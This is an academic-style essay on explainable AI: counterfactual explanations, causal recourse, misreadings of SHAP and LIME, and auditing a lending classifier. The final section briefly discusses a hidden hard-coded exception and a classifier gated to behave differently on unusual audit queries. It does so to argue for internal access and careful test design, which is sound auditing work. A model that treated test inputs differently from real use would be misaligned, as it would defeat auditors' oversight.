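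A stricter definition would count only groups in which every feature is needed. Nearest counterfactuals normally meet it, but those copied from real cases often don't. The preference for small changes can conceal some causes, as in Alex's case, but it also keeps irrelevant features out of the explanation.

Baron's own solution is to give people two lists. The first, which could be a searchable database, contains every cause, found by trying all possible values of each feature and each group of features. The second contains ordinary counterfactuals chosen for their practical usefulness. The complete list could require a million queries for six features with ten possible values each, and $10^{20}$ for twenty such features. Baron acknowledges that someone would still have to show that the computation is feasible.

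*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) argues that a satisfactory explanation needs a causal equation as well as counterfactual cases. An applicant who knows that 2 × income + savings must reach 10 can work out every counterfactual herself. This standard seems right, but it is hard to meet. If a lender can state an exact and readable equation, its model is hardly a black box. If it can offer only a local approximation, the applicant needs to know where the approximation fails.

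### Mathematics, causes and reasons

Buijsman has since moved away from describing models in causal terms. *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (Buijsman, 2026) argues that a trained model is an abstract mathematical object, distinct from any computer's implementation of it. Causes operate in the computer's chips, while the model's output depends on its input the way the result of a calculation depends on the numbers in it. Explanations should therefore describe this dependence, which is still counterfactual but, strictly speaking, not causal.

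The change makes little difference to the method. Buijsman says the easiest way to find out what a model would do with another input is to run an implementation of the model on that input, and that the result will be right as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works.

That proviso matters to people refused by a real system. Suppose a lender's computer rejects an applicant because a bug cuts the last digit off her income. The mathematical model would have approved her, so explaining that model would not explain her refusal. Submitting the same application again would produce another refusal, but adding an extra digit to her income might reveal the bug. An experiment on a running system provides evidence about that system, including its bugs, and it seems reasonable to describe the result as causal.

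A causal explanation of a decision is also different from a justification. If a bank officer tells an applicant that her income was too low, she will probably assume that the officer considered this a good reason to refuse her. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that people should not interpret the outputs of explanation methods this way. On one view it discusses, giving reasons for a decision means showing what made it seem good to the decision-maker, which assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Black-box models don't meet this condition. Treating their explanations as reasons could give people false expectations and lead them to rely on the models too much.

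An experiment can show that the applicant's postcode changed the decision, but not that the lender was right to use it. She may still be entitled to a justification, which has to come from the lender.

### Useful simplifications

Some critics think methods like LIME don't explain the model at all. They argue that a surrogate computes a different function from the black box and sometimes disagrees with it, so it offers a plausible story instead of the actual basis for the decision. Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* recommends models that people can understand directly, which are sometimes just as accurate.

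One reply is that scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up no space and did not attract one another. A more accurate equation corrects for both, but students who learn the simple law still gain some understanding of gases. The false assumptions make the law easy to use and indicate which details can usually be ignored. By analogy, LIME replaces a complicated function with a short linear one and sets the weights of minor features to zero. On this view, a zero weight is an idealisation, meaning that the feature makes no important difference near this input.

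The analogy counters the claim that an inaccurate explanation can never provide understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular LIME explanation is a good idealisation. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, for instance at high pressures, and they can check it against measurements. A LIME explanation usually comes with no indication of where it fails. At some kernel widths, LIME also gives zero weight to a feature that matters. An analyst can check whether a feature with zero weight matters by changing it and querying the black box. Rudin's practical advice still holds, since there is little reason to idealise a complicated model if a simple one makes equally good decisions.

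### Recourse when one change brings another

So far the analyst has changed entries on a form, which are the inputs to the lender's program. An applicant who wants a loan has to change her actual circumstances, and these affect one another. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) explains that counterfactuals in both causal inference and explainable AI examine what would have happened under different circumstances, but that the two fields use and interpret them differently.

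Her income is 3 and her savings are 2, so her total is 8. When we changed one feature at a time, she needed one more unit of income, or £10,000. But suppose each extra unit of income also brings her an extra unit of savings. If her income rises by $\delta$, she gains $2\delta$ points from income and $\delta$ from savings. She needs 2 more points, so a rise of 2/3 is enough. This is about £6,700 more income, which brings her about £3,300 more savings.

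More generally, if each unit of income changes her savings by $c$ units, she needs

$$2(3+\delta) + (2+c\,\delta) \ge 10, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{2}{2+c}$$

as long as $c$ is greater than −2. A negative $c$ is quite possible. The better-paid job might be in an expensive city, or require a course that she pays for from her savings.

| Effect of one unit of income on savings | Rise in income she needs | Her total if she follows the advice "income +1" |
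|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.67 | 11, approved |
| 0 | 1 | 10, approved |
| −1 | 2 | 9, refused |
| −2 | no rise is enough | 8, refused |

The explanation "income +1" is true of the program in every row because it assumes that savings stay at 2. If she followed it as advice, she would raise her income more than necessary in the first row and still fail in the last two.

The direction of the effect matters as well. Income and savings may rise together in the lender's data, but if income affects savings and not the reverse, saving more won't raise her income. Someone who used only the correlation might tell her to save 2/3 of a unit more, expecting her income to rise by the same amount, but her total would reach only 8.67.

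*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2021) makes the general argument that useful recourse has to be a causal intervention instead of a search for the nearest point. Karimi's example is advice to get more education. Studying for a degree takes time and affects later salary, so a counterfactual that changes education but leaves age and salary alone describes something the applicant can't do. Advice that ignores such effects may be impossible to follow or fail to change the decision.

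The calculation needs a structural causal model, which consists of equations for how each variable depends on its causes and a probability distribution for the outside factors the equations don't explain. Judea Pearl's procedure for using one has three steps. Suppose savings = income + $u$, where $u$ has mean zero and stands for everything else that affects a person's savings.

- **Infer the person's own factors.** The applicant has an income of 3 and savings of 2, so her $u$ is −1. She saves one unit less than is typical at her income.
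- **Make the change.** Set her income to 3.67.
- **Predict the rest.** Her savings become 3.67 − 1 = 2.67, and her total is 10.

The first step prevents the lender from treating her as an average person. Someone with average savings would need an income of only 3.33. At that income, this applicant would have savings of 2.33 and a total of 9, so the lender would refuse her again.

The equation relating income to savings is hard to know. The lender can look up its approval rule, but how much of a raise a particular applicant will save depends on her, and she may well know that better than the lender does. A lender without a reliable causal model could tell her the rule, or several combinations of income and savings that it would approve, and let her judge which she can reach.

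### Gaining approval and becoming creditworthy

The applicant could also borrow £10,000 from her family and leave it in her account until the lender has checked her balance. Her savings would rise by two units, her total would be 10, and the lender would approve her. But she would be no better able to repay the loan, and might be less able to, since she would also owe her family money.

A lender looks at savings because people who have them tend to repay. That might be because savings help people through a bad month, or because careful people both save and repay. If only the second is true, even genuine new savings would improve an applicant's chance of approval without making her more likely to repay. A rise in secure income would probably improve both her chance of approval and her likelihood of repaying.

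Recourse therefore raises two causal questions, one about the effect of an action on the decision and one about its effect on repayment. Experiments on the classifier help with the first but can't answer the second, because the classifier scores a changed application based on how people with those entries behaved in the past, and most of those people didn't get their entries by following the lender's advice. If many applicants start putting borrowed money in their accounts, savings will predict repayment less well. The lender may then retrain the classifier, and the advice will stop working.

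An explanation doesn't help someone if it gets her a loan she can't repay. But a lender that recommends only changes it believes improve repayment may hide an easier route to approval, which would be evidence that its rule is poor. The lender would be more honest if it described the changes that lead to approval and said which of them it expects to help with repayment.

### Whether every explanation needs a causal model

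In a 2026 position paper, Karimi makes the much broader claim that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". He argues that its disputes persist because researchers neglect the true causal model of the system they want to explain. He divides the field into six questions. Two are about what explains the data's distribution and what factors generate the data. Two are about how the model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work. The last two are about why the model made a particular decision and why a different input would have led to a different decision.

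According to his two theorems, the true structural causal model is both sufficient and necessary to answer all six questions accurately and completely, so anyone with an incorrect causal model will get at least one wrong.

The sufficiency theorem is plausible, because the causal model specifies all the relevant quantities. The necessity theorem proves less than it seems to. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model exactly. He then assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. The theorem follows almost immediately, since a wrong model must then disagree with the true one on some question. Karimi says the result is not a tautology but defines an ideal, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers try to approximate though nobody has it.

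Even if one accepts the ideal, and so needs the causal model to answer all six questions together, some of them can be answered without it. For example, whether the lender's program would approve an income of 4 with savings of 2 is a question about the model alone. Anyone can answer it by typing in the numbers, without knowing whether income affects savings or whether either affects repayment. They don't need to know how the program works either, since the formula and the table give the same answer. An analyst who believed that the table program used the formula would be wrong about its internal causal structure but would still predict every decision correctly.

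Karimi's proof doesn't account for this because it assumes only observational data. He writes that without causal information, one can estimate how outputs vary with inputs, but hidden common causes or reverse causation may distort the result. This would be a problem for someone who tried to infer the lender's rule by watching applications arrive, but not for an analyst who chooses the inputs herself, because nothing about the applicant's life determines what she types.

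He is also unclear about which causal model he means. He distinguishes the classifier from the causal model of the world, and his theorems concern the process that generated the data. Elsewhere he assigns questions about the classifier's architecture to a causal model of the classifier itself, whose variables are the network's layers and outputs. If he means this second model, a full account of how the classifier works does require it, but only in the sense that one needs to know the program. This gives no reason to think that explaining the program requires knowing what causes repayment.

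The thesis is much stronger for Karimi's own example of a question about decisions, "How can I change my loan rejection?", where the world's causal structure makes the difference between 2/3 and 1, or between success and failure. His conclusions are also milder than his title. He accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough for detecting patterns or biases, and that the causal knowledge required depends on the person's purpose. He admits that finding the true causal model is often infeasible, because hidden common causes can mislead the search, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and several causal structures can fit the same data equally well.

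### Attributions read as facts about the world

Researchers often make the opposite mistake and treat an explanation of a model as if it described the world. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined more than 700 business papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME. In 42 per cent of the 150 papers that used one of these methods to explain a model, the researchers drew conclusions about the data instead of the model.

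Some papers concluded that a feature had a positive or negative effect on the outcome, others that one feature mattered more than another, and still others that certain features mattered most. One paper claims that its SHAP values show what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and that managers should plan their services accordingly. Another recommends a machine-learning model with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression. Of the 150 papers, 109 had appeared in what the review counts as top journals, so the problem isn't confined to obscure outlets.

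The 42 per cent measures how common these conclusions are, not how many are false. To test how reliable such conclusions might be, Ragodos and colleagues simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features, so that they knew each feature's true effect. They trained accurate models on the data and checked whether SHAP and LIME gave the right signs, ranking and top features. The explanations typically did not match the true effects, often not even in sign, and the match got worse with more features. This happened even when the features were independent and the model had all the relevant ones.

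Part of the failure comes from SHAP's comparison with the average, which can give a below-average income a negative value even if income always raises the score. Plotting the values against income would still show them rising. Dividing each value by the feature's distance from its average brought the explanations closer to the true effects, and so did averaging over several accurate models. Combining SHAP with LIME didn't help much, and none of the remedies solved the problem completely.

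Even a perfect match would not have justified the advice to hotel managers. Ragodos and colleagues compare explanations with marginal effects, which describe how an outcome varies with a feature in the data. They note that marginal effects are causal only if further assumptions hold, such as that no relevant variable is missing. Suppose well-run hotels have both good breakfasts and helpful staff, but guests care only about the staff. If the data cover breakfast but not staff, an accurate model will rely on breakfast, and an accurate explanation will show this, but improving breakfast would not make guests more satisfied.

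The review recommends using attributions to propose hypotheses and then testing them by other means. The hotel could improve breakfast at a random half of its branches and compare guests' ratings between the two groups. If the ratings don't differ, the attribution may still have described the model correctly.

### Extending a finding to untried conditions

An experiment on a model covers a finite number of inputs, but its users also want to know how the model treats other inputs. What they can infer depends on what else they know about the model. If an auditor knows that the lender's program compares a weighted sum with a threshold, she can learn nearly everything about its decisions from a modest number of well-chosen queries. If the program might be a lookup table, any row she hasn't tried could contain anything. The theorems on what explanations reveal formalize this point. Extending query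 results to untested inputs therefore often depends on a claim about the model's internal process, which queries alone can't establish.

Conditions outside the program can change too. Karimi appeals to the principle that causal mechanisms are independent, so a change of environment typically alters only one of them. Suppose the lender expands into a country where extra income brings no extra savings. The approval rule stays the same, so an income of 4 and savings of 2 still lead to approval. But the advice to raise income by 2/3 no longer works, because it would bring the applicant's total to only 9.33. The principle helps to identify which findings need checking again, but it doesn't guarantee that the others still hold. The lender might retrain its classifier for the new country, which would change the rule as well.

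Rare exceptions best illustrate the case for giving auditors internal access. Suppose a programmer adds a line that approves anyone with savings of exactly £7,413, and savings are spread evenly over 100,000 possible amounts. An auditor who submits 1,000 random applications has about a 1 per cent chance of including that amount. If she can read the code, she will find the line in minutes. Stephen Casper and co-authors argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

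Even with internal access, a model can still be hard to understand. In a neural network, the exception could be spread across many weights rather than written in one line of code. Karimi describes mechanistic interpretability, which traces the computations inside a network, as successful and exact causal discovery. He adds that people can't follow billions of small components, so researchers need to group them into larger units that people can understand. Even without that understanding, access to the weights allows faster and more thorough searches for failures, including exact counterfactual searches that outsiders can't run. It also lets auditors check that the model they audited is the one in use.

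A well-designed black-box test can still support a precise claim. The auditor should decide what she wants to establish before she starts, and draw her test cases at random from the population the claim is about. If the program matches its stated rule on all 1,000 random applications, she can be 95 per cent confident that it departs from the rule on less than about 0.3 per cent of such applications. This bound holds whether the program is a formula, a table or a neural network, but only for the version she tested and for similar applicants, so she has to repeat the test after an update or a move to a new market. If the lender has a motive to deceive her, her queries also have to look like ordinary applications, because a gated classifier could treat unusual ones differently.

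The random test remains correct even if the program contains the £7,413 exception, because the exception affects far fewer than 0.3 per cent of random applicants. But an applicant who knows about it can use it every time. Random sampling measures how often a fault occurs when nobody is trying to exploit it. The auditor has to search deliberately for faults that someone might exploit, and the code or the weights are most useful to her in that search.
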